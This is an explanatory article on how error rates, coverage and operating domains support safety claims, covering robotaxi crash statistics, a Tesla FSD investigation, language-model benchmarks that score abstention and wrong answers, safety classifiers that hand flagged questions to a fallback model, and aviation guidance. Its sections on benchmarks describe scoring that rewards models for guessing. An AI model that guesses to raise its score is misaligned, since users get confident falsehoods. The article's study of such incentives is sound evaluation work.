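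The federal reports don't include mileage, so nobody can calculate crash rates from them alone. A company with ten times as many cars will probably report more crashes even if its cars drive more safely. Some crashes appear several times, and some companies learn more than others about their crashes. Until a change in 2025, companies also had to report very minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. According to the IIHS, only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the other companies' crash rates can't be worked out from these reports.

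*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) calculated crash rates by combining federal crash reports with mileage that companies had given to California's regulators. In San Francisco, Waymo's driverless cars had a lower crash rate than human ride-hail drivers, while those of its competitor Cruise had a much higher one. The study covered only about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise.

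*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars and people, so it doesn't need mileage. If crashes at junctions make up a smaller share for driverless cars than for people, the cars must be doing relatively better there than in other situations. The method works for every company that files reports. But it can't show whether a company has few crashes or many, because a company with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

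### What does the RAVE checklist ask for?

Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024), in *RAVE Checklist* (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), make fifteen recommendations for comparing the crash records of automated and human-driven vehicles. They come from Waymo, Cruise, the IIHS, the reinsurer Swiss Re and several universities, among others, so companies with an interest in the results helped to write the recommendations. They say the checklist isn't meant to prescribe particular data or methods.

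The checklist's main recommendation is to make the crashes and the exposure (miles or other opportunities to crash) comparable between automated and human drivers. Researchers should correct for differences in reporting and driving conditions as well as they can. If a bias remains, they should test how much it matters or choose the assumption that makes the automated system look less safe. Under the checklist, they should also describe the deployment precisely, report the uncertainty, document every step so that others can repeat it, and be careful about drawing conclusions on severe crashes from minor ones.

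The recommendation to report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, the measure Tesla's reports used, prevents a common misreading. Suppose one system drives 1,000,000 miles per crash compared with 750,000 for people, and another drives 500,000 compared with 250,000. Both go 250,000 miles further between crashes than people do, but the first has 25 percent fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50 percent fewer.

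The two crash rates must also use the same unit. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, and vehicles traveled 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts how often its own vehicles crash, so the second figure is the right comparison. If the first were used, a fleet as safe as human drivers would look almost 80 percent worse.

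Waymo says its hub follows the checklist, and it publishes the crash lists and mileage that others need to repeat its calculations. Goodall could not repeat Tesla's calculations because the company's reports contained neither crash counts nor total miles. Lin and colleagues accept that operators often have the only data good enough for a fair comparison, even though they have an interest in the outcome. They propose an "evaluation contract" that would set out the assumptions behind each comparison.

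### Does the car notice when it can't see?

Matching assumes that a system stays in the conditions it was designed for. A US investigation of Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), concerns cars that may have failed to detect when those conditions ended. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system that needs human supervision. It relies on cameras alone, so it includes a monitor, called degradation detection, that is meant to warn the driver when fog, sun glare or dust impairs the cameras.

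NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024, after a Tesla using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, it moved to an engineering analysis, often the last step before a recall. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or didn't warn the driver until just before impact. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* adds that in some incidents FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

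The monitor may therefore have accepted images it should have rejected and rejected others too late for the driver to respond. Tesla updated the monitor after the fatal crash, but according to Jalopnik the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

Nine crashes can't show how often the monitor fails, because NHTSA selected only cases that ended in a crash, which leaves out the times when a driver received a warning and took over safely. NHTSA also believes the true number of crashes like these nine may be higher, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented it from identifying them consistently.

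An overall crash rate would probably not reveal a higher risk in poor visibility. If 1 percent of miles were driven in poor visibility and the crash rate there were ten times as high as elsewhere, the overall rate would be only 9 percent higher than if visibility made no difference. To find out whether the monitor works, investigators need to know how many miles drivers covered with FSD in such conditions, how often the monitor warned them and how much time they had to respond.

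The investigation has since turned to what Tesla knew and how it warned drivers. A Chinese report by 快科技, *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), based on an Electrek article, describes 24 requests for information that NHTSA sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026, with a deadline of 12 August. One is for records connected with an internal document about radar, which Tesla began removing from its cars in 2021. The inquiry also covers a 2024 change in which Tesla replaced FSD's red, audible warning of degraded performance with a silent yellow one.

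## What does accuracy mean for a language model that declines to answer?

Accuracy can be the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, or the share of the questions it attempts. For a model that answers everything, the two are equal. If it replies "I don't know" to some questions, they drop out of the second figure, just as a monitor's rejections drop out of an accepted-input error rate. The model in effect chooses its own operating domain, one question at a time. Nobody writes this domain down in advance, and two models that take the same test will usually choose different ones. Coverage links the two figures:

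accuracy on all questions = coverage × accuracy on attempted questions

A model that declines questions it would probably get wrong can raise its accuracy on the questions it attempts, while its accuracy on all questions stays the same or falls.

### How SimpleQA grades an answer

An early test that kept the two figures apart was OpenAI's SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced. It has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. A second language model compares each response with the reference answer and gives it one of three grades:

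- *Correct* means that the response contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it.
- *Incorrect* means that something in the response contradicts the reference answer, even if the response is hedged. Naming the right footballer and adding that another one may have scored too is incorrect.
- *Not attempted* means that the response doesn't fully give the reference answer but doesn't contradict it either.

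The table shows four of the eight models in the 2024 results, all of them now old.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct, as a share of attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 44.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 20.6% |

(The paper prints 38.0 percent for GPT-4o in the last column, but its other figures give 38.6.)

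GPT-4o scored 9 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on all questions but 6 points lower on the questions each model attempted. Claude 3 Haiku declined three-quarters of the questions and got a fifth of the rest right, so declining often does not guarantee that the remaining answers are good. Declining helps accuracy on attempted questions only if a model can identify which of its answers are doubtful. Wei and colleagues tested this by asking models to state their confidence. Answers with higher stated confidence were right more often, but the models consistently overstated their confidence.

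These error rates are much higher than people would see with ordinary questions. SimpleQA's question writers checked four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one was wrong. This favored inputs that a system may fail on, which an in-domain test leaves out.

Wei and colleagues also combined the two accuracy figures into an F-score, their harmonic mean, which equals twice the number of correct answers divided by the total number of questions plus the number attempted. One more guess therefore raises the F-score on average whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model with an F-score of 40 percent would gain on average from any guess with more than a 20 percent chance of being right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing and suggest subtracting points for wrong answers to prevent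 this.

### How do two OpenAI models compare?

In September 2025, OpenAI published a paper on why language models produce plausible falsehoods, or "hallucinations". The accompanying post, *Why language models hallucinate*, compares the SimpleQA results of o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which OpenAI describes as its successor in the GPT-5 documentation. OpenAI published the figures in the first three rows below, and the rest are derived from them.

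| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Coverage (derived) | 48% | 99% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions (derived) | 46% | 24% |
| Right minus wrong, in points (derived) | −4 | −51 |

Across all questions, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini. But gpt-5-thinking-mini is almost twice as accurate on attempted questions, and it gives about a third as many wrong answers.

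The two measures differ so much because o4-mini's extra attempts were nearly all wrong. For every 100 questions, it attempted 51 more than gpt-5-thinking-mini and got 2 more right and 49 more wrong. If gpt-5-thinking-mini had guessed at the 52 questions it declined, three correct guesses would have put it ahead of o4-mini on all-question accuracy.

These figures give only one point on each model's risk-coverage curve, so they don't show how the models would compare at equal coverage, which would be the fairest test of their knowledge. If o4-mini had answered only the 48 percent of questions it was most confident about, it could have got up to half of them right.

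### Should a wrong answer cost points?

If a test awards one point for a right answer and none for anything else, guessing can raise the score but never lower it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that declining is never the best response under such scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth may give partial credit, though possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains a falsehood. They conclude that developers who optimise models for these tests encourage them to guess, and that adding a few separate tests for hallucination won't be enough to change this.

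The proof shows which behaviour earns the highest score, but not how much of the hallucination in real models comes from this incentive. Measuring that would require an experiment that changed the scoring during training. OpenAI's figures suggest that developers can resist the incentive, since the company replaced o4-mini with a model that scored two points lower on SimpleQA accuracy.

All-question accuracy also has advantages. It scores every model on the same questions, and no model can improve its score by declining to answer. A wrong answer may also do the user little harm if it is easy to check, as when a programmer can test code before using it.

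Scoring a model only on the questions it attempts can reward too much declining, since a model could reach 100 percent by answering a single question correctly. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. Declining can also require very little knowledge. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in that language, while a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate its confidence.

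The compromise is to give one point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and a penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues derive the penalty from a confidence threshold *t*:

penalty for a wrong answer = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

If a model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*). This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model gains by answering only when it is more confident than the threshold. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 points for 75 percent and 9 points for 90 percent. (The paper gives 2 points for 75 percent, which doesn't fit its formula.)

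With any penalty above about 0.04 points for a wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher than o4-mini on SimpleQA. With a penalty of 1 point, both scores are negative, so a model that declined every question would beat them with a score of zero. This result is reasonable for someone who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, because asking either model these questions would have left them worse off.

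The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the harm it does, which Kalai and colleagues consider impractical to work out for each application and group of users. They propose that testers state the confidence threshold in the instructions for each question, so that the model can adjust how readily it answers. The same model could then do best at every threshold, whereas with a hidden penalty, a cautious model may do best only at some settings. Testing a model at several stated thresholds would also show whether it declines more as the penalty rises.

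The scheme also gives no penalty for declining, even though a person whose question goes unanswered may have to look the answer up, ask an expert or do without. The same problem arose in the medical trials with unreadable photographs.

### How do current models score when errors count against them?

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of this kind called AA-Omniscience. At launch, a right answer scored plus one, a wrong answer minus one and declining zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero.

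Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 follows with 48 and its Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, but Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on all questions. The published scores are enough to work out roughly what Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.1 did.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
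| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Right, as a share of all questions | about 59% (derived) | 68% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | about 5% (derived) | about 22% (derived) |
| Right, as a share of right and wrong answers | about 93% (derived) | about 76% (derived) |
| "Hallucination rate" | 11% | about 69% (derived) |

Fable 5.1 gives 9 more right answers per 100 questions and 17 more wrong ones. It would have the better score if a wrong answer cost less than about half a point. Someone who can check answers quickly might therefore prefer Fable 5.1, and someone who has to rely on them might prefer Gemini 4 Carbon. (Artificial Analysis grades some responses as partial answers. They are neither right nor wrong in this table.)

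Artificial Analysis calculates the "hallucination rate" in the last row by dividing wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including refusals. Fable 5.1's rate of 69 percent means that when the model fails to give the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one instead of declining, not that 69 percent of its answers are false. OpenAI uses the same term for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which for Fable 5.1 would be about 22 percent.

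A model that knows a lot can have a high hallucination rate under this definition and still give few wrong answers. Suppose one model gets 90 questions in 100 right, gets 8 wrong and declines 2. Its hallucination rate is 8 ÷ 10, or 80 percent. Another model gets 10 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 60. Its rate is 30 ÷ 90, or 33 percent, but it gives almost four times as many wrong answers.

A low hallucination rate also doesn't show that a model knows much, because a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. On the benchmark's earlier version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1 percent, but it is a very small model that presumably declined most of the questions. A low rate still raises a model's score on the company's overall index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on the benchmark counts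 for 10 percent of that index, and the share of failures in which the model gave no wrong answer counts for 5 percent. A model that declined every question would earn a third of the credit available for this benchmark.

A single net score can also hide a change in behaviour. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5, on the earlier version. Accuracy rose from 65.4 to 67.2 percent, and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6 to 72.6 percent. These figures imply that wrong answers rose from 22.0 to 23.8 percent of all questions, which matched the gain in correct answers and left the net score level. With a penalty of 2 points per wrong answer, the older model would have scored higher.

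### Which system took the test?

Fable 5.1's results are labeled "default fallback" because another model answered some of the questions. Anthropic runs safety classifiers, programs that check requests for sensitive topics such as biology and cybersecurity, and a flagged request can go to an older, less capable model. These monitors flag questions by topic, whereas a model that says "I don't know" is supposed to decline based on how likely it is to be wrong. A classifier may therefore flag questions the model would have answered correctly.

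Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports tests of two versions of the same underlying model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 has safeguards in certain areas and is for general use. Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards, and only vetted partners can use it. Anthropic chose between the two for each test and noted which one it used. Where the safeguards' classifiers don't respond, the two versions have broadly similar scores. Where they do, Claude Opus 4.8 takes over, and Fable 5 scores about as well as that model.

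For part of its work on chemical and biological risks, Anthropic tested a third version, an earlier snapshot without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. A refusal in such a test could make the model look less capable than it is. Anthropic didn't compare this snapshot directly with the final Mythos 5 but expects their capabilities in this area to be similar.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how several outside testers of Fable 5 decided to count blocked questions. Vals AI, a testing company, published two scores for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

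| Treatment of blocked questions | Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 answers them | 93.18% (second place) |
| Each counts as a failure | 55.56% (94th place) |
| Left out | 89 to 100% (derived) |

The range in the last row is calculated from the other two rows. Their 37.62-point difference comes from blocked questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so Fable 5 itself answered at most 62.38 percent of the questions. It got 55.56 percent of the full set right, which is at least 89 percent of the questions it answered.

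The same choice made almost no difference on Vals AI's overall index, where Fable 5 scored 75.14 percent with the substitute model and 74.92 percent with refusals counted as failures. An average over many business tasks can therefore hide a very large effect in one subject.

Testers who ran Agents' Last Exam, a set of long computer tasks, separated the tasks Fable 5 handled alone from those Opus 4.8 took over. Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 23.8 percent for GPT-5.5 and 15.8 percent for Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 17.6 percent on the tasks Opus 4.8 took over, and 22.0 percent overall. This breakdown is more informative than a single overall score, but the figures don't quite agree. The article reports that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of tasks, while an overall rate of 22.0 percent implies that Opus 4.8 took over only about 15 percent.

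### What does each result tell a user?

A test of the bare model measures what it can do when nothing blocks its answers. This is the relevant figure for Mythos 5's vetted partners and for estimating how much harm the model could do without safeguards. The test doesn't show how often a member of the public will get an answer, or which model will write it.

A test with the safeguards on is closer to ordinary use, but the right score depends on the product. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 automatically took over flagged requests and the user got a notice. Developers who connected to Fable 5 directly got a refusal unless they had set up a substitute. For them, 55.56 percent on GPQA Diamond was a realistic result with the default settings, while 93.18 percent was closer to what people got in the apps. Neither score measures how well the underlying model could have answered the blocked questions.

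The results also apply only to the classifiers in use at the time. Anthropic said it had favoured broad coverage to release Fable 5 sooner and would make the classifiers more precise later. Such a change can alter the score even if the model stays the same.

The share of questions blocked in a test also doesn't show how many a user will have blocked. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, fallback occurred in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. On GPQA Diamond, the classifiers blocked at least 37 percent of questions. Both figures can be correct, because most people don't mostly ask graduate-level science questions. A biologist could have requests blocked far more often than the average user, while an accountant might have none blocked.

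## What must a report state before an in-domain figure can support a safety claim?

The report must state what keeps the system inside its domain in service, how many out-of-domain inputs get past that safeguard, how the testers chose their data, and what happens to the inputs the system rejects. With that information, an in-domain figure is often the best one to use.

### When is an in-domain figure the right one?

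It is fair to judge a machine-learning system by its performance inside its domain if it will never run outside it. Similarly, a kitchen scale made for loads of up to 5 kilograms isn't inaccurate just because it misreads a 20-kilogram sack.

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is about railway applications, gives an example from manufacturing in which a model checks photographs of welds for defects. Experts limit the photographs to a range of brightness, a rotation of at most 30 degrees either way, and a shift of the part by at most 5 millimetres. A factory can control its lamps, cameras and the clamps that hold each part, so it can keep nearly every photograph within these limits. An error rate that included unlit or upside-down photographs would therefore be of no use to it.

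A test on all kinds of inputs also has a weakness. Unlike an in-domain result, its result depends on which out-of-domain inputs the testers include, as it did in the flight tests at Cochstedt.

An in-domain test supports a narrower safety claim. Hodge and colleagues point out that safety claims for an autonomous system are conditional on its operating domain, and that nobody can assume they hold outside it.

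### Can a monitor make up for an imperfect model?

A model may miss its target even inside its domain. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, argue that a monitor is then a practical way to manage the risk. Ideally, they say, a model would meet its requirement across its whole domain, such as getting 99.9 percent of predictions right, but in practice it is very hard to get above 99 percent.

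To close that gap, a monitor would have to be very good at finding errors. A model that is 99 percent accurate gets 1,000 of 100,000 inputs wrong. If the monitor rejects 5,000 inputs, the system can make at most 95 errors (0.1 percent) on the 95,000 it accepts, so the monitor must catch at least 905 of the 1,000 errors. The three monitors in the runway test together caught only about half the errors while rejecting two-fifths of the images.

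Kaakai and Raffi rely on more than the monitor. Because engineers design safety-critical systems so that no single fault can cause an accident, one wrong prediction in 100 need not be dangerous. A model that keeps making wrong predictions is a greater risk, because another fault may occur before it recovers. Kaakai and Raffi therefore propose checks on three timescales. The first examines the current input or output, the second searches recent outputs for signs of trouble such as oscillation, and the third projects the current trend to predict when the output will leave its permitted range.

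If accidents require a run of errors, testers need to know how often such runs occur and how long they last. An average error rate over shuffled test images can't show either.

The paper also lists design principles from Confiance.ai, a French research programme with many industrial partners. One principle is that a monitor should not fail for the same reasons as the model it checks. The model-scope monitor in the runway study violated this principle.

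Kaakai and Raffi report a test of the first kind of check on a model that inspects welds for the carmaker Renault. The team tested the model on altered images and found that it did well only within certain ranges of brightness and blur. Simple rules then flagged photographs outside those ranges. LNE, a French testing and certification laboratory, evaluated the rules on 11,000 images, counting an alarm as correct if the image had medium or strong degradation.

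| Type of degradation | Degraded images flagged (recall) | Alarms that were correct (precision) | False alarms per 100 correct ones (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical motion blur | 90% | 68% | 47 |
| Horizontal motion blur | 96% | 68% | 47 |
| Too dark | 99% | 79% | 27 |
| Too bright | 100% | 75% | 33 |

The rules rarely miss a degraded image. Kaakai and Raffi say that high recall matters because passing a faulty weld as sound is dangerous, but the test counted degraded images, not wrong verdicts on welds. Without an error rate for the images that the monitor accepts, the results can't show that the monitored system reaches 99.9 percent accuracy or any other target. The precision figures also depend on the proportion of test images that were degraded. In a factory where nearly all photographs are clear, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

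### From an error rate to a safety claim

An in-domain error rate supports a claim about safety in service only if four premises are true:

- Something in service enforces the domain, such as a fixed lamp, an altimeter or a monitor.
- Testers have measured how many outside inputs get through and how many errors these cause.
- The test data represent the domain, with each condition about as common as it is in use.
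- The fallback is safe when it takes over.

A domain's limits are easiest to enforce when a few numbers describe it. EASA notes that monitoring the limits can be relatively simple for tabular data but much harder for images and language. No image monitor is perfect, and even a few inputs from outside the domain can cause a large share of the errors, so the monitor's rate of missing such inputs also needs to be measured.

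Representing the whole domain is difficult when it has many parameters. Dividing each of ten parameters into five ranges gives almost 10 million combinations. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) addresses EASA's expectation that developers demonstrate complete coverage of a component's domain, with no critical gaps. A test set may also stop representing the domain over time. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* warns that when the inputs drift, a model operates in conditions that nobody has properly evaluated.

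The premise about the fallback is often untested, as it was at Cochstedt.

### How does a safety target become an error target for a model?

Even if all four premises are true, someone has to decide how low the error rate must be. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how to derive a limit from the safety target for a whole aircraft system. The example is a system that warns pilots, who remain the main safeguard, when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. A neural network searches each camera image for a sign, and the system alerts the crew if the network detects one in at least 6 of 12 successive images.

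The derivation starts with the aircraft and works down to a single image:

1. A malfunction of the alert counts as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour.
2. A fault tree, which shows how component failures combine, divides this allowance among the possible causes. Signs that the machine-learning component misses get 4 in 10,000 per flight.
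3. Aircraft encounter two No Entry signs per flight on average, so the allowance is halved to 2 in 10,000 for each sign.
4. The last step is to find the highest miss rate per image that keeps the system within this allowance.

For the last step, Pai assumes that the network misses the sign in each image with probability *p*, independently of the other images. The system misses a sign if the network misses it in 7 or more of the 12 images:

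probability of missing a sign = sum, for *i* from 7 to 12, of C(12, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ

Here C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. (The paper prints the last exponent as *n* − 1, but its results fit the version here.)

The probability reaches 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 12.4 percent. Pai leaves a margin by setting the limit at 10 percent, where the probability is about 0.5 in 10,000. A system can therefore miss only one sign in 20,000 even when its network misses the sign in one image out of ten.

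The limit depends on the confirmation rule. If the system needed only 5 detections, the formula would allow a miss rate of about 17 percent per image. An earlier analysis of the same system, using a different probability distribution, chose 5 detections and allowed 19 percent. By Pai's formula, that combination would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the target. Requiring fewer detections also makes false alerts more likely. Pai doesn't model false alerts yet and says this makes his requirements too optimistic.

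Pai also works out how many test images are needed to check the network's miss rate. If the measured rate may differ from the true rate by at most ε, except with probability δ, a general bound gives

number of independent images ≥ ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

He sets ε to 1.2 percentage points, half the margin between 10 and 12.4 percent, and δ to 1 in 1,000, which requires 26,393 images. This figure is pessimistic because the bound holds for any distribution. With Pai's alternative, the normal approximation, about 6,800 images would be enough.

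### Where can the derivation fail?

The formula requires independent errors, and Pai acknowledges that successive images from a moving aircraft aren't independent. At the top taxiing speed of 15 metres per second, the pilot needs about 66 metres to react and brake. The system has to work from at most 85 metres away, so it has about 1.2 seconds to take the 12 images. The network will therefore often miss a sign in all 12 images or in none.

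Pai answers that the formula only sets the requirements, and that developers must check the finished component on realistic image sequences. This works if they check how many signs the system misses as well as how many images the network gets wrong. Suppose the network misses 1 sign in 100 in every image of it, perhaps because the paint has faded, and misses the other signs in 9 percent of images. Its overall miss rate is 9.9 percent, which is within the limit, but the system misses about 1 sign in 100, which is 50 times the target of 2 in 10,000. By the rule for tests without errors, testers would need about 15,000 independent signs without a miss to confirm that target directly.

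The derivation also assumes in-domain inputs. Pai assumes that the camera works and is calibrated, that nothing in view resembles a No Entry sign, and that the images arrive uncorrupted. The rest of the system must ensure that the network receives only in-domain inputs.

Whether the system meets the target depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose fog is outside the domain and the network misses foggy signs in half the images. By the formula, the system then misses 39 percent of foggy signs. If 1 sign in 100 is in fog, the system misses 0.39 percent of all signs, about 20 times the target, even though its in-domain results haven't changed. To meet the target, no more than about 1 sign in 2,600 could be in fog. This target is for a failure that regulators class as minor, and the targets for severe failures are far stricter.

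Pai suggests including abnormal inputs in the domain when setting and testing the network's error rate. This would make the in-domain figure more useful, but only if the test data contained those inputs in realistic proportions.

### What do current rules ask for?

In its 2024 guidance, EASA expects a component to perform as tested when its inputs are inside its domain. Developers must also analyse what happens when inputs are outside the domain, for example after a sensor fails. EASA lists three safeguards that developers can combine: monitoring that detects inputs outside the domain, functions that keep the component working as intended, and functions that keep the whole system safe. If conditions are outside the whole system's domain, EASA says the system cannot do its job, and alerts and procedures must keep the operation safe.

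For a quantitative safety assessment, EASA wants performance metrics that conservatively estimate how often each kind of failure will occur. Developers should add a margin for the difference between a model's results on its training data and on new data. An error rate measured on hand-picked, easy inputs would not be conservative. According to Pai, the guidance doesn't explain how to derive a metric and an acceptable value for it from a safety target, which his method is meant to do.

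Because experience is limited, EASA will not initially accept applications in which any machine-learning item needs either of the two highest levels of development assurance.

The guidance is not binding, and its successors are still proposals. EASA (2026) lists two of these proposals in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities. On 10 November 2025, the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. On 3 June 2026, the agency also published a proposed third issue of its guidance and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue adds other AI techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

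The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. It is a general law for all sectors, but its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, so authorities have to apply the two together.

The conference paper also suggests questions for authorities to ask developers, including where the domain's boundaries are, what the system should not be used for, and whether the test evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. A developer with only an in-domain error rate could not fully answer the last question.

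*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes ISO 21448, a standard for cars on the safety of a system's intended function. The standard emphasises defining the operating domain, detecting when the system has left it and triggering a safe fallback. According to *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a newer specification, ISO/PAS 8800 from 2024, covers the assurance of AI in vehicles.

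UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, covers the safety case for a single system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by documents and test results, that a system is acceptably safe. It is a good place to state the four premises, since each can be a separate claim with its own evidence.

### The evaluation contract

Comparisons between systems need further assumptions. Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write these down in an evaluation contract before interpreting any data. The contract covers five ways the evidence may not fit the claim. The last column applies the contract to the No Entry system.

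| Possible mismatch | What the contract requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Define the capability and check that the measured outcome represents it | Count missed signs as well as missed images |
| Exposure | State the opportunities for failure | Divide by the number of signs the aircraft passed |
| Domain | Define the conditions the claim covers | Give the share of signs in fog or darkness |
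| Data capture | Document how events are recorded and classified | Explain how testers found the signs that the system missed |
| Governance | Settle data access, the basis of comparison and independence | Let outside testers analyse the recorded images |

Lin and colleagues want evaluators to start with the claim and then work out what evidence it needs. They think the usual mistake is to start with whatever data are available. They also want developers to plan the evaluation before deployment, because unrecorded information may be impossible to recover. For example, if a system doesn't log the inputs its monitor rejects, nobody can calculate its coverage later.

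Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the contract is still only a concept, and nobody has shown how well it works outside driving. It is broader than the RAVE checklist, which applies only to crash records. It is meant for claims that one system is better than another, but most of its requirements are just as useful for comparing a system with a fixed safety target.

### Which figures should a report give?

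Suppose a factory tests weld-inspection software on 20,000 consecutive welds and leaves none out. An ultrasonic check shows whether each weld is actually faulty. As the fallback, human inspectors judge the welds whose photographs the monitor rejects. The factory's target is to pass no more than 3 faulty welds per 1,000 welds. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| What to report | Result |
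|---|---|
| Operating domain | Rotation up to 30 degrees, shift up to 5 mm, stated ranges of brightness and blur, all fixed before the test |
| Share of inputs outside the domain | 1,000 ÷ 20,000 = 5.0% |
| In-domain error rate | 190 ÷ 19,000 = 1.0% |
| Unmonitored error rate | 440 ÷ 20,000 = 2.2% |
| Outside inputs that the monitor accepts | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20%, with 60 errors |
| Coverage | 18,440 ÷ 20,000 = 92.2% |
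| Accepted-input error rate | 231 ÷ 18,440 = 1.25% |
| Accepted-input error rate in the worst group (one of the cameras) | 87 ÷ 3,000 = 2.9% |
| Undetected-error rate | 231 ÷ 20,000 = 1.16% |
| Availability cost | 1,351 ÷ 20,000 = 6.8% |
| Failure rate of the fallback | 78 ÷ 1,560 = 5.0% |
| System failure rate | (231 + 78) ÷ 20,000 = 1.5% |
| Faulty welds passed as sound | 40 ÷ 20,000 = 0.20% (at most 0.26%, with 95 percent confidence) |

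The last row supports the claim that the factory meets its target, provided that the welds are roughly independent and production stays as it was during the test. The in-domain error rate alone could not support this claim, because it combines faulty welds that the software passed with sound welds that it failed, and it leaves out the 60 errors on outside photographs and the inspectors' 78 mistakes. The factory should also investigate the camera with the 2.9 percent error rate, because it could miss its target if more of the work moved to that camera.
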